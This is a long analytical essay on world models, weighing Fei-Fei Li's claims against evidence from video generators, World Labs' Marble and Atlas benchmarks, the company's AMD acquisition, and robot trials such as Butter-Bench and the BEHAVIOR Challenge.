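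The results were more encouraging when only the combination of objects was new. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and standing sticks, which fell and hit one another. Of the 70 possible combinations, the team kept ten for testing. Human judges called 67 percent of the largest model's videos physically abnormal when it had trained on six combinations, and 10 percent when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, the rate was 24 percent. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should seek variety rather than volume, but the number of training videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

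These experiments are strong evidence that a model can predict video accurately without learning a general law, much as the orbit model predicted the planets' motion without learning the law of gravity. They are weaker evidence about commercial generators, because the largest model tested had 456 million parameters and was trained only on simple shapes. A generator trained on a vast range of footage will encounter fewer speeds and sizes outside its training data, so copying and interpolation may work in many cases. But a robot's surroundings vary continuously in many respects at once, including speed, viewpoint, lighting and the position of its own joints, so nobody can film every combination.

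### Skills that nobody trained

Researchers at Google DeepMind are more optimistic about what video training can achieve. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Yuxuan Li and colleagues compare video generators with early language models, which learned translation and arithmetic as by-products of predicting text. They gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, without any additional training, and analysed 18,384 generated videos across 69 tasks. They judged the results by eye for 62 tasks and measured them for the other seven.

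Veo 3 could outline the objects in a picture about as accurately as Google's image editor Nano Banana, though less accurately than specialised software. It could also move a red circle through a maze. On five-by-five mazes it found a valid route within ten attempts 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did poorly on mazes given as images. On mazes given as text, it did better than Veo 3 when they were small but worse when they were nine-by-nine. This supports Li's view that language is a poor medium for some spatial problems and suggests ordinary video generation may be a better one.

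Ten attempts is generous, however. A 78 percent result is compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from about 14 percent, if all the mazes were equally hard, to 78 percent, if the model always solved some and never solved the others. A robot reaching for a cup usually can't pick the best of ten attempts, as a film-maker can with clips.

The evidence about physics is weaker. Veo 3 produced plausible videos of objects floating or sinking, air resistance slowing a fall, and things catching fire, and it could show which objects fit into a backpack. The researchers generated twelve videos per task and judged for themselves which succeeded. They treated any success as a sign of ability and reserved "reliably" for success rates close to 100 percent. They did not measure physical accuracy, but referred readers to existing benchmarks that do. A language model also rewrites the prompts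 before they reach Veo, so the language model may have solved some of the tasks, such as the Sudoku puzzles. However, the researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes and several other key tasks from the picture alone.

Robert Geirhos and Priyank Jaini helped lead both this study and Physics-IQ. The two sets of results are compatible because video training can produce skills that no one planned without making them reliable. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether more of the same training will be enough to make them so. Optimists extend the argument about next-token prediction to video, saying that predicting well requires learning how things move. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on recorded video can't act and observe the results, as a child does with a toy, so it can't easily separate causes from coincidences. *World Models* (2026), a survey published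 in June, still treats this as an open question and concludes that current generators capture regularities, such as objects usually falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

### Generated worlds as a planning aid

A video generator may not need perfect physics to be useful. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting software agents consult video generators before acting. At each step, the agent proposes several plans, such as moving forward or turning left, and the generator produces a video of each plan's predicted result. The agent compares the videos, carries out the most promising plan, observes the actual result and starts again. The score is based on success at the task, not on how good the videos look.

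Generated video helped most when the agent needed to know what it would see from another position. In one task, the agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. A multimodal model alone succeeded in 50.3 percent of 551 trials, and in 64.8 percent with videos from Runway Gen4. In another task, the agent had to find the spot where someone had taken a photograph, and the best generator raised the success rate from 35.4 to 46.5 percent.

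Generated video helped very little with manipulation. In 200 trials with a simulated robot arm, the multimodal model succeeded 44.5 percent of the time alone and 46.5 percent with the best generator. Chance could easily produce that difference of four successes. None of the five generators without additional training improved the result. The best generator raised a weaker controller's success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, but that only matched the multimodal model working alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difficulty of modelling contact, friction and objects that bend. Their results fit the distinction Li drew at Cisco between moving through a space and handling the things in it.

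Visual quality was a poor guide to usefulness. The team scored it with two programs trained to match human preferences, and models with high scores often did no better at the tasks. Success depended more on controllability, meaning how closely the predicted view matched what the agent would see after the action. A small generator with 1.5 billion parameters, given extra training on examples of actions and their results, reached 61.0 percent on the recognition task. Wan 2.1, which is more than nine times larger and produces attractive clips, reached 58.3 percent without that training and 62.6 percent with it. These results favour the sceptics' view that watching is not enough, and Li's view that developers need records of actions as well as more video. But the best recognition score came from Runway Gen4, which had no extra training and received its instructions as text, so the results are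 not conclusive.

The generators also had trouble over longer periods, because they could retain little of what had happened earlier. In unfamiliar surroundings, some generated video that didn't reflect the agent's actions and was more typical of web video. All the tests took place in simulators, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. However, *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey published in May 2026, reports that a newer test, WorldArena, again found a gap between how realistic the video looks and how useful it is to a robot.

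### Interactive worlds in 2026

The clearest progress is in how long a generated place stays the same. In late 2024, the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft in which a model generated every frame. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that if a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the location and produced a new world. Genie 2, which followed a month later, could keep track of places out of view for about ten seconds, and Genie 3 extended this to several minutes in 2025, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI* reports that, according to DeepMind, its researchers did not explicitly program this memory, which makes it another example of a skill that came from training.

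Genie 3's worlds still stayed coherent for only a few minutes when Google presented the system at a conference for game developers in the spring of 2026. TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* describes worlds that began smoothly and then lost coherence. These results refute Li's November remark that coherence lasts only seconds, at least for the leading interactive systems, but they are consistent with her claim at Cisco.

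Google DeepMind announced the next version, Genie 4, on October 27. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement among the improvements. But Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), which gives the example of a castle that has gained a tower by the time the visitor comes back. Only selected testers have access, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026), so outside researchers can't yet run the moved-object test that Li and her Stanford colleagues proposed on it.

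World Labs' Marble keeps a place stable by storing the scene. In Google DeepMind's Genie 4, by contrast, Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep the simulation coherent and continuous, according to the company's *Genie 4* page. If that works as described, general-purpose models of the kind Li criticised are now helping to provide the consistency she said generated worlds lacked.

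## World Labs' own record: its models, its users and its investors

At Cisco, Li presented World Labs' Marble as a model that keeps a scene geometrically consistent, unlike video generators. Her company's products are the obvious place to look for evidence that specially built models can do something general-purpose models can't. But nearly all of the evidence comes from World Labs itself, which chose most of the tests, ran them and selected the examples.

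### How Marble builds a scene

World Labs opened Marble to the public on November 12, 2025, after a two-month preview. In the simplest case, the user types a sentence or uploads one picture, and Marble invents whatever the prompt leaves out, including everything behind the viewer. Users who want more control can supply several pictures, each assigned to one side of the scene, or a short video of a real place. The launch post, World Labs' *Marble* (2025), also introduced Chisel, an experimental tool that lets the user build a rough layout from boxes and flat planes to set where the walls and furniture go, and describe the style in words. The same layout can become a kitchen in a castle or on a space station.

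The company recommends Gaussian splats as the most faithful format for the finished scene. Each blob has a position, a size and tilt, a colour, and an opacity that fades smoothly away from its centre. To colour one pixel, a program goes through the blobs along the line of sight, from front to back, and adds up

colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …,

where c is a blob's colour and α its opacity at that point. Suppose a white blob from a cup, with an opacity of 0.8, is in front of a brown blob from a wall, with an opacity of 0.5. The pixel is then 80 percent white and 10 percent brown (0.5 × 0.2), and whatever is behind the wall blob supplies the last 10 percent.

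Because the blobs stay put, any program that saved its scenes this way would show a returning visitor the same cup in the same place. The model determines which blobs are saved, and therefore whether the cup has a plausible back, is the right size, and stands on the table instead of floating a centimetre above it. Li's contrast with video generators was therefore correct, but a return visit tests the saved file more than the model's understanding.

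World Labs has been fairly open about Marble's limits. Parts of a scene can break down into visual errors, and the back of a table or the far corner of a room may be less sharp than the centre. To address this, the company offers a tool that generates more detail in a region the user selects. Two months before Marble's launch, World Labs' *Bigger better worlds* said the model at the time was for environments, not people or animals. Li also called the product early and limited in her February talk.

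Marble's most important limit is that its scenes are static. It can add smoke, flames or running water to an exported video, but not to the stored world. World Labs described interaction as an opportunity for future models. Marble was incomplete at launch by the standard of Li's essay of the same month, which required a world model to respond to actions.

### Where Marble fits in Li's scheme

In June 2026, Li divided world models into renderers, simulators and planners. She placed Marble between renderers and simulators and called it her company's first move into simulation because it outputs a collision mesh as well as splats. A physics engine uses this mesh, a surface made of triangles, to detect which objects touch.

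With such a mesh, a simulated ball dropped on Marble's table will land on it instead of falling through, but the physics engine does the simulating. The mesh gives the table's shape but not its friction, and someone has to supply the weight of anything meant to move. World Labs also describes the collision mesh as low-fidelity and meant for coarse simulation, so a cup might be only a bump on the tabletop. Li's definition of a simulator requires a representation that is geometrically, physically *or* dynamically faithful, and Marble meets it through geometry alone.

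The June essay also helps to reconcile Li's November remark that video is plentiful with her emphasis on scarcity at Cisco. In it, World Labs wrote that renderers can draw on abundant internet video, while simulators need 3D data with explicit geometry, materials and physical properties, which is "orders of magnitude scarcer". Li's third claim, about the shortage of data, is therefore much more plausible for simulators and planners than for world models in general.

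World Labs was also pursuing the approach whose weaknesses Li described on stage. It had built its own renderer, *RTFM* (Real-Time Frame Model), which generates video as the user moves around and runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip. In the June essay, Li grouped it with Google's Genie 3 among the models that lack an explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. When World Labs released it, less than four months before the Cisco talk, the company presented the absence of explicit 3D as an advantage. According to World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), the model learned from large-scale video without explicit 3D representations and was designed to improve with more data and computing power.

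### How Atlas generates a new view

Atlas, which World Labs announced on September 1, 2026, combines the two approaches. Marble had reached version 1.1 in April, according to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, and Atlas is meant to power its later versions. A language model's context is the text it works from. Atlas also has a context, but each picture in it has a position in 3D space. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls this a "spatial context".

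1. The user supplies one or more pictures. Each has a camera pose, which records where the camera was and which way it pointed. If the pictures show the same place and overlap, software can estimate the poses from objects that appear in more than one.
2. The model encodes the pictures and their poses as one sequence, the spatial context.
3. The user specifies the pose of a new, imaginary camera.
4. The model generates a picture of what that camera would see, by removing noise in steps as most video generators do. It can also produce a depth map, which gives the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel.
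5. The new picture joins the sequence, and the model uses it in generating later views, which helps keep them consistent.

A depth map is enough to locate each visible point in space. If the camera is at position C, and a pixel looks in direction r (an arrow of length 1) at a surface a distance d away, the point is at

P = C + d·r.

Repeating this for every pixel in every view gives a cloud of points. Atlas then fills the gaps and turns the cloud into splats, the format Marble uses.

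In one of the company's examples, Atlas generated an aerial view of a garden from a single photograph taken at ground level. The garden was accurate, but Atlas made up everything around it. Given a second photograph, of a cottage next to the garden, it got the cottage right too but still invented the main house. With a third photograph, it got the whole scene right. Film-makers can use invented details, but they are dangerous for a robot, which might plan a route through a hallway that doesn't exist. Atlas can avoid this by estimating depth only for the pixels in the original photographs.

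In a Hacker News discussion started by johnsutor (2026), a World Labs co-founder, posting as jcjohns, placed Atlas between a renderer and a simulator. It isn't a planner, because it doesn't predict actions, but it can help train one. The co-founder added that the company is not betting exclusively on explicit 3D, and that the model produced many of the views in the announcement without an underlying 3D scene. This significantly qualifies the case for Marble, because if Atlas can keep a place consistent without storing it as a 3D object, explicit 3D is only one way to achieve geometric consistency.

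The poses are still a form of the built-in spatial structure that Li recommended in her November essay. Atlas receives each new viewpoint as exact numbers, whereas Genie 3 receives keyboard commands and has to learn how pressing a key changes the view. But a camera pose specifies only the viewpoint, so a user can ask what the cup looks like from the left and has no equivalent way to tell the model that someone has pushed it.

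Motion is Atlas's weak point even when nobody interferes. A commenter in the same discussion noticed that time seemed to stop in the company's videos whenever the camera moved. The co-founder pointed to examples with moving cars and waves, but agreed that this needed improvement. World Labs also shows simulations in which robots handle rigid, jointed and soft objects, but it says Atlas "aids in" building them, so other software presumably supplies some of the physics.

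### How accurate is it?

World Labs published two comparisons with other models. In the first, outside raters watched pairs of videos and judged which followed a requested camera movement better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75 percent of votes, to Google's Gemini Omni Flash in 81 percent, and to Seedance 2.5 in 94 percent. The test favoured Atlas, because Atlas received the path as coordinates and its rivals received a written description. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The result is encouraging for a director who wants a particular shot, but the raters judged only the camera's path, not whether the scene had the right shape.

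The second comparison is more relevant to Li's claims. Each model received photographs with their camera poses and predicted the 3D position of every pixel. The score is the average relative error, roughly the distance between the predicted point and the true one, divided by the true point's distance. Atlas averaged 2.53 percent over seven datasets, and the best of five specialised open-source models averaged 2.87 percent. For a point 4 metres away, those errors are about 10 and 11.5 centimetres.

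| Dataset | Contents | Atlas: error (%) | Best specialised model on that dataset: error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| DTU | Objects photographed in a laboratory | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| ETH3D | Buildings and outdoor places | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| ScanNet | Real rooms | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| 7-Scenes | Small indoor spaces | 3.78 | 3.93 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 4.24 | 4.02 |
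| KITTI | Streets filmed from a car | 6.00 | 6.02 |

Atlas's results vary widely across the seven datasets behind the average. On the first four, its error is between 11 and 38 percent lower than that of its best rival. On the last three, which are harder for every model, Atlas is slightly ahead on two and behind on one. The best rival differs by dataset, and choosing the best specialised model for each would give an average error of 2.67 percent. Atlas's lead over that combination is only about 5 percent. But Atlas is one model that also generates video, so matching specialised models at their own task is a real achievement if the figures hold up.

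The comparison probably missed a strong competitor. In May, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a model that reconstructs scenes directly from images. Its code page (Facebook Research, *VGGT-Omega*) marks the main May version as unsuitable for benchmarking and lists a retrained version, dated September, for that purpose. World Labs published its results on 1 September.

Atlas is harder to compare with the general-purpose models Li criticised. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's depth estimates had an average error of 10 percent, about four times Atlas's, but the scenes were different and Atlas had the exact camera poses. A fair test would give both models the same photographs and camera information. World Labs also did not report Atlas's accuracy without the spatial context, so its results don't show how much of the model's performance comes from its 3D design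 and how much from its size or the quality of its data.

So far, outside evidence on Atlas is mostly impressions. One commenter in the thread that johnsutor started called it by far the best model yet for reconstructing a space from a few photographs, but was judging from the company's examples. Another explored the sample worlds on the website and found that some objects, including a drum set and a vending machine, were flat layers that couldn't be viewed from another side. That would be a serious failure of geometric consistency if it is common, but one visitor's report isn't enough to tell.

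SiliconANGLE wrote that the real test would come when users could try to replicate the results. They have been able to since November 12, when World Labs released Atlas with a set of tools and a programming interface. *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) describes one of the tools, Viewfinder, which reconstructs a scene from overlapping photographs and exports it as video or splats. A week earlier, the company had shown a real-time version called Frameboy. Anyone can now photograph a room with a phone, reconstruct it and check the distances with a tape measure.

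### Data or computing power?

At Cisco, Li emphasised data over scale, but World Labs' Atlas announcement mostly emphasises scale. The company says most progress in modern AI has come from scaling up simple algorithms with more data and computing power. It trained Atlas models of increasing size, found that each new level of computing power brought new abilities, and expects this to continue.

These statements are compatible if computing power and data are both in short supply, but they weaken Li's claim if it means that model size will not limit progress. They are also hard to check, because World Labs published no curve or error figures for the smaller models and did not say whether it used the same training data for every model size. If the larger models were also trained on more data, the improvement can't be credited to computing power alone.

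*VGGT-Ω* provides some of the missing evidence because it varies model size and the amount of training data separately. The error in predicted points fell from 0.107 to 0.046 across four model sizes, the largest with about ten billion parameters. It fell from 0.275 to 0.073 across five training sets, which ranged from roughly ten thousand items to a million or more. Both series include the value 0.073, so they probably share a model. If so, more data cut the error by 73 percent, and a larger model cut the remaining error by 37 percent.

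This supports a moderate form of Li's third claim. Over the range the researchers tested, adding data helped more than enlarging the model, but a developer who used all the data with a small model would have missed a large improvement. Generalist also found that its robot models needed both. The result depends on the starting points, though, and a team that began with plenty of data and a tiny model might conclude that size mattered more.

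*VGGT-Ω* also reports that the internal representations its model learned while reconstructing scenes improved vision-language-action models, and concludes that reconstruction could be a scalable way to train spatial understanding. Li's conjecture that rendering, simulating and planning rest on the same knowledge predicts this kind of transfer, so the result supports it. Because the researchers had no stake in Marble, their result is better evidence for the conjecture than anything in World Labs' announcements.

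### Who uses the models

Li's fifth claim was that spatial AI would find early uses in games, film, architecture and design, robot training and mental health research. Tools exist for all five fields. Since January 2026, developers have been able to generate Marble scenes from inside their own software (World Labs, *Announcing the World API*, 2026). World Labs also maintains a showcase of community projects and a collection of case studies. The evidence of finished work varies a great deal from field to field.

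The clearest example comes from film. On Lenny's podcast in November 2025, Li said that film-makers working with Sony had shot videos using Marble scenes as sets, and had told her that it cut their production time by a factor of 40. The videos are finished work, but the figure is secondhand and comes from the company selling the tool. Film suits the technology well because a set only has to look right from where the camera goes.

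Games are a less certain case. Marble's scenes load into standard game software, and a player can walk around in them, but a game also needs objects that respond. Two commenters on the Atlas announcement disagreed about whether the model could help with blocking out, an early stage of design in which developers arrange rough shapes to test a level. One was excited about trying many layouts quickly. The other called Atlas "completely useless" for this because splats have no solid surfaces for a player to bump into. Neither described a game they had made with Atlas. The November release includes a tool that converts splats into meshes, which partly answers the second commenter's objection.

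The architectural uses that World Labs and reviewers describe are mostly visual, such as showing a client how a museum or a bedroom might look. Investment in the company by Autodesk, whose software many architects use, is evidence of interest. Measuring a room requires more accuracy than presenting it. With an average error of 2.5 percent, a reconstruction could put a wall 4 metres away about 10 centimetres from its true position. A client would probably not notice, but a carpenter fitting cupboards would. Atlas's error on the ScanNet rooms was half as large, or 5 centimetres at the same distance, which is still too much for fitting cupboards.

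World Labs itself did the documented robot-training work. After buying the simulation startup SceniX in July, the company trained robots in simulated copies of real tasks and ran them on real hardware. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) calls the tasks "customer-inspired" but names no customer.

Mental health research is the use of Marble with the least evidence. Li told Rachitsky that a team of psychologists had approached her company about using Marble, and the launch post lists therapeutic environments among the projects in its showcase. Both show interest, but neither is a finished study that reports how many patients took part, which scenes they saw and how they responded.

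So Li's fifth claim holds up best for film, where appearance matters most and physics matters least. Marble also competes directly with ordinary video generators in that market. World Labs' best-documented customers are using Marble for work that renderers already do. Li wrote in June that renderers were by far the most commercially mature kind of world model, but that their output could not be trusted for designing a building or training a robot.

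### The billion-dollar round and the sale to AMD

World Labs (2026) announced its $1 billion round on February 18. Autodesk contributed $200 million, and the other investors included Emerson Collective, Fidelity, the technology company Sea, and the rival chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. World Labs did not disclose its valuation, which press reports put near $5 billion. A round of this size usually takes more than two weeks to negotiate, so Li was probably raising money when she spoke at Cisco.

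AMD agreed to buy the whole company seven months later. Li says in Oreskovic's *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (2026) that the company was founded on the belief that language alone is not enough, because the universe "isn't made up of words". AMD announced on November 16 that the purchase was complete, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li now reports directly to Lisa Su. When the companies signed the agreement, Dina (2026) reported in *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2bn in stock* that Li's co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall would continue to lead the research team with her.

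The price AMD paid for World Labs in September was 64 percent above the company's February value if the reported $5 billion included the new money. If it didn't, World Labs was worth about $6 billion after the round, and the increase was 37 percent. AMD paid in its own shares, so the value of what the sellers received also depends on AMD's share price. That price hardly moved after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the purchase to change AMD's prospects much.

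Investment on this scale shows that well-informed people took Li's programme seriously, and it gave her team money to pursue it. AMD was better informed than most because its venture arm had first invested in an earlier round, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and the two companies had worked together since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD's chips. With that much access, AMD would probably have noticed if the technology didn't work.

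But investors don't have to believe a company's claim to invest in it. Suppose a fund believes that a startup has one chance in ten of becoming thirty times as valuable and will otherwise fail. The expected return is three times the investment (0.1 × 30), so the fund can sensibly invest even though it expects the company to fail. Cisco, AMD and Nvidia also had reasons of their own, since each sells equipment that companies need to train and run large models. AMD said it invested because World Labs' researchers would help it understand how AI models are changing and design its products accordingly. That help would be worth paying for even if language models turned out to understand the physical world.

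The sale also changed Li's incentives. In February she ran a startup with less computing power than the leading laboratories, and she said that data mattered more than computing power. In September, explaining why she was joining a company that sells computing power, she wrote that without a focused hardware effort AI is "hobbled in efficiency. And scale." Both statements may be sincere, and *VGGT-Ω* suggests that both contain some truth. With AMD's chips, her team could train larger models on a fixed set of data and publish each model's errors, which would show how much computing power alone can improve a model like Atlas.

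## Robot trials: what happens when these models have to act

Robot trials are a stricter test than benchmarks of Li's first claim, that fluent models lack a reliable understanding of the physical world. A robot that misjudges the position of a cup knocks it over and has to deal with the result, while a model that makes the same mistake in a benchmark only loses a point. Robot trials are also relevant to her fourth claim, that general-purpose robots are a long way off because manipulation is unsolved. But researchers run many of these trials in simulation, which makes the robot's job easier in several ways.

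### Why manipulation is hard

A robot has to touch an object to manipulate it, which leaves little room for error. If its gripper opens to 10 centimetres and a cup is 8 centimetres wide, the robot has 1 centimetre to spare on each side. If it misses by more than that, it pushes the cup away. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's depth estimates were off by 10 percent on average, or 10 centimetres at a distance of one metre.

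A camera is often least useful at the moment of contact. When a robot grasps a cup, one finger has to go behind it, out of sight, and the hand may block the view as it closes. Even a perfect view wouldn't show how hard the robot should squeeze.

Small errors also add up. If a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, assuming the errors are independent. If the robot can notice a failed step and try it once more, it fails a step only 0.25 percent of the time, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.9975¹⁰, or about 98 percent. Noticing and repairing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, although some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be repaired.

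### Language models in charge of a robot

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, wanted to measure a language model's judgement separately from its dexterity. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a small wheeled robot with no arms. The model received photographs and a map and issued commands such as "drive", "rotate" or "go to these coordinates". Conventional software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance.

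The job was to deliver butter to someone in the building. The team split it into five parts, tested the whole delivery as a sixth task, and gave each model five attempts at each task. Three people did the same tasks by steering the robot from a web page. They had the same tools as the models and didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task (success rate, %) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
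|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Identify the one with butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait for the recipient to confirm pick-up | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short legs | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40 percent) and GPT-5 in nine (30 percent), so the models' ranking could easily be due to chance. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

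Part of the gap between the models and people is social. Grok 4, for example, announced a delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Excluding the tasks that involve noticing an absence or waiting for confirmation raises Gemini's average to 55 percent and the human average to 100 percent.

The remaining failures are closer to what Li described. When planning a route, the models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the destination, even when walls were in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 percent score on this task to luck, because its repeated failed attempts made the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was within range. In another trial, Claude turned right and then left twice to get a better view of a paper bag, concluded that it was lost and gave up.

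Extra training on robotics didn't obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google adapted for reasoning about physical surroundings, averaged 27 percent. But it may derive from a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two differed by only four successes.

Andon Labs does not seem to have published a repeat with 2026 models, but other groups have since run broader tests. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that results depended heavily on how much of the movement the language model had to produce itself. When models moved a simulated arm directly, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and several completed none. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

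Results were much better when a vision-language-action model proposed the movements and the language model supervised. The pair still did worse overall than the vision-language-action model alone, although the strongest language models helped with tasks it couldn't do by itself. Models could also steer a four-legged robot through simple surroundings when separate software handled its gait, but they failed when they had to remember a layout or keep track of the robot's position.

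OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later, and its results were much stronger on some tasks. The robotics company Galbot tested it in simulation for *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten single-arm tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials without help from any robot model. π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 18. Neither model had been trained on data from these tasks.

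Astra did much worse when the task required two arms and careful contact. On ten such tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 50 trials alone and in 24 of 50 when it reviewed and corrected movements proposed by a version of π0.5 trained for those tasks. In the combined trials, π0.5 supplied 86 percent of the movement. On tasks with many-fingered hands, which Galbot scored out of 100 with partial credit, Astra averaged 17 alone, π0.5 averaged 44, and the two together averaged 62. In one trial, Astra reported that it had stood an egg upright while the egg was still on its side.

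Astra was good at deciding what should go where, which takes a fair amount of spatial understanding. It was poor at coordinating fingers, as Li's argument about training data predicts. Her first claim doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

Astra is also slow. A 30-second walking trial took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or 2 hours and 46 minutes. Galbot paused the simulation during each call, which can't be done in the real world.

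*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study on the website of the AI developer SenseNova, measured how much more often Astra succeeds when it is allowed more movements. The researchers let Astra study recorded demonstrations and write notes and small programs for itself before each test. They then allowed it up to ten times the usual number of movements. On RoboDojo, the benchmark from which Galbot took its two-armed tasks, the extra movements roughly tripled the success rate, to 81.9 percent. About three quarters of the attempts that were unfinished at the usual limit eventually succeeded.

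The ten-step calculation showed the same effect of retrying. This result also shows that a model can have considerable ability and still score low under a strict limit. But the study found that Astra often had trouble telling whether an action had physically worked and could not reliably recover from serious or irreversible mistakes.

### A hundred household tasks

The best evidence on progress comes from Li's research group at Stanford. She co-authored BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 everyday activities in simulated houses, and a yearly competition, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, uses some of them. The robot has two arms on a wheeled base, and its tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A person steering the robot needs about six minutes for a typical task.

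The organisers rank entries by Q-score, the average share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. If the task is to put four cups in a cupboard and three end up there, the robot scores 0.75. The organisers also report how often the robot completes a whole task.

The first BEHAVIOR Challenge, in 2025, had 50 tasks, with 200 recorded demonstrations of each. Three independent researchers won with a system built on π0.5, which they describe in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). Their system achieved a Q-score of 0.26. It completed 12.4 percent of the hidden test tasks, and five of the 18 entries completed none of the public ones, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

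The winning team, the Robot Learning Collective, lists some of the reasons. Many moments in a task look alike, so a robot without a memory of its past actions can't tell what to do next. A closed fridge, for example, looks the same before and after someone puts the milk away. And every demonstration was a success, so the robot had no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

These were the latest results when Li spoke at Cisco, and they supported her. By November 2026 the results had changed. The second edition had 100 tasks and seven houses instead of three, and it cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. The organisers ranked the leading entries by running them on hidden versions of the tasks. The results below come from the 2025 leaderboard and from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that finished second.

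| Year | Team | Place | Tasks | Q-score | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 1st | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4 |
| 2025 | The North Star | 4th | 50 | 0.120 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | The North Star | 1st | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2 |
| 2026 | IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 2nd | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2 |
| 2026 | Cyber | 3rd | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6 |

Performance also improved on the original 50 tasks, so easier new tasks don't fully explain the higher scores in 2026. The 2026 runner-up had a 38 percent completion rate on the original tasks in its own tests, compared with 11 percent for the 2025 winner on the public versions, even though the runner-up had less time. If every task had ten independent steps, the winning rates would correspond to about 81 percent success per step in 2025 and 93 percent in 2026.

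The second- and third-placed teams both used world action models, which predict video and robot movements together. He and colleagues adapted Cosmos 3, a model from Nvidia, to generate about two seconds of future video and the robot's movements over that time. They argue that vision-language-action models often have poor spatial understanding. The ranking is consistent with this argument and with Li's view that a robot benefits from predicting how a scene will change.

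The comparison is imperfect, though. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry, an improved version of the previous winner that was still based on π0.5. It scored 0.371 on the original 50 tasks, up from 0.260. It used a single trained model for everything, while the runners-up added separately trained components for 17 groups of tasks and for four skills, such as picking and placing. In one test, the task-group components alone raised the Q-score from 0.434 to 0.494.

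Both systems were also told which of the 100 tasks to do and had trained on 200 demonstrations of it. This is a much narrower test than a general-purpose robot would face, since its owner might ask for anything.

The runners-up also published a figure that bears on the word "reliable" in Li's first claim. Their system had completed 79.5 percent of the test cases at least once across their past evaluations, but it completed only about 41 percent in a normal run. Most of the chores were therefore within reach of some version of the system, but no version could do them reliably.

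General-purpose models did surprisingly well on the same tasks. Larchenko and colleagues tested Astra on 14 tasks that their own model had done badly. Astra's average Q-score on these tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their model. Astra had practised on other versions of each task and kept notes. During the test, it could use one tool to get the exact position of every visible point and another to move the hand to a chosen position.

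The results depended heavily on the tools. When the system estimated positions from ordinary images, the hand missed objects by centimetres. With positions from the depth camera, the largest error was about a thousandth of a millimetre, but only a simulated camera is that accurate. The comparison also favours Astra, because the team chose tasks on which its own model was weak. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars.

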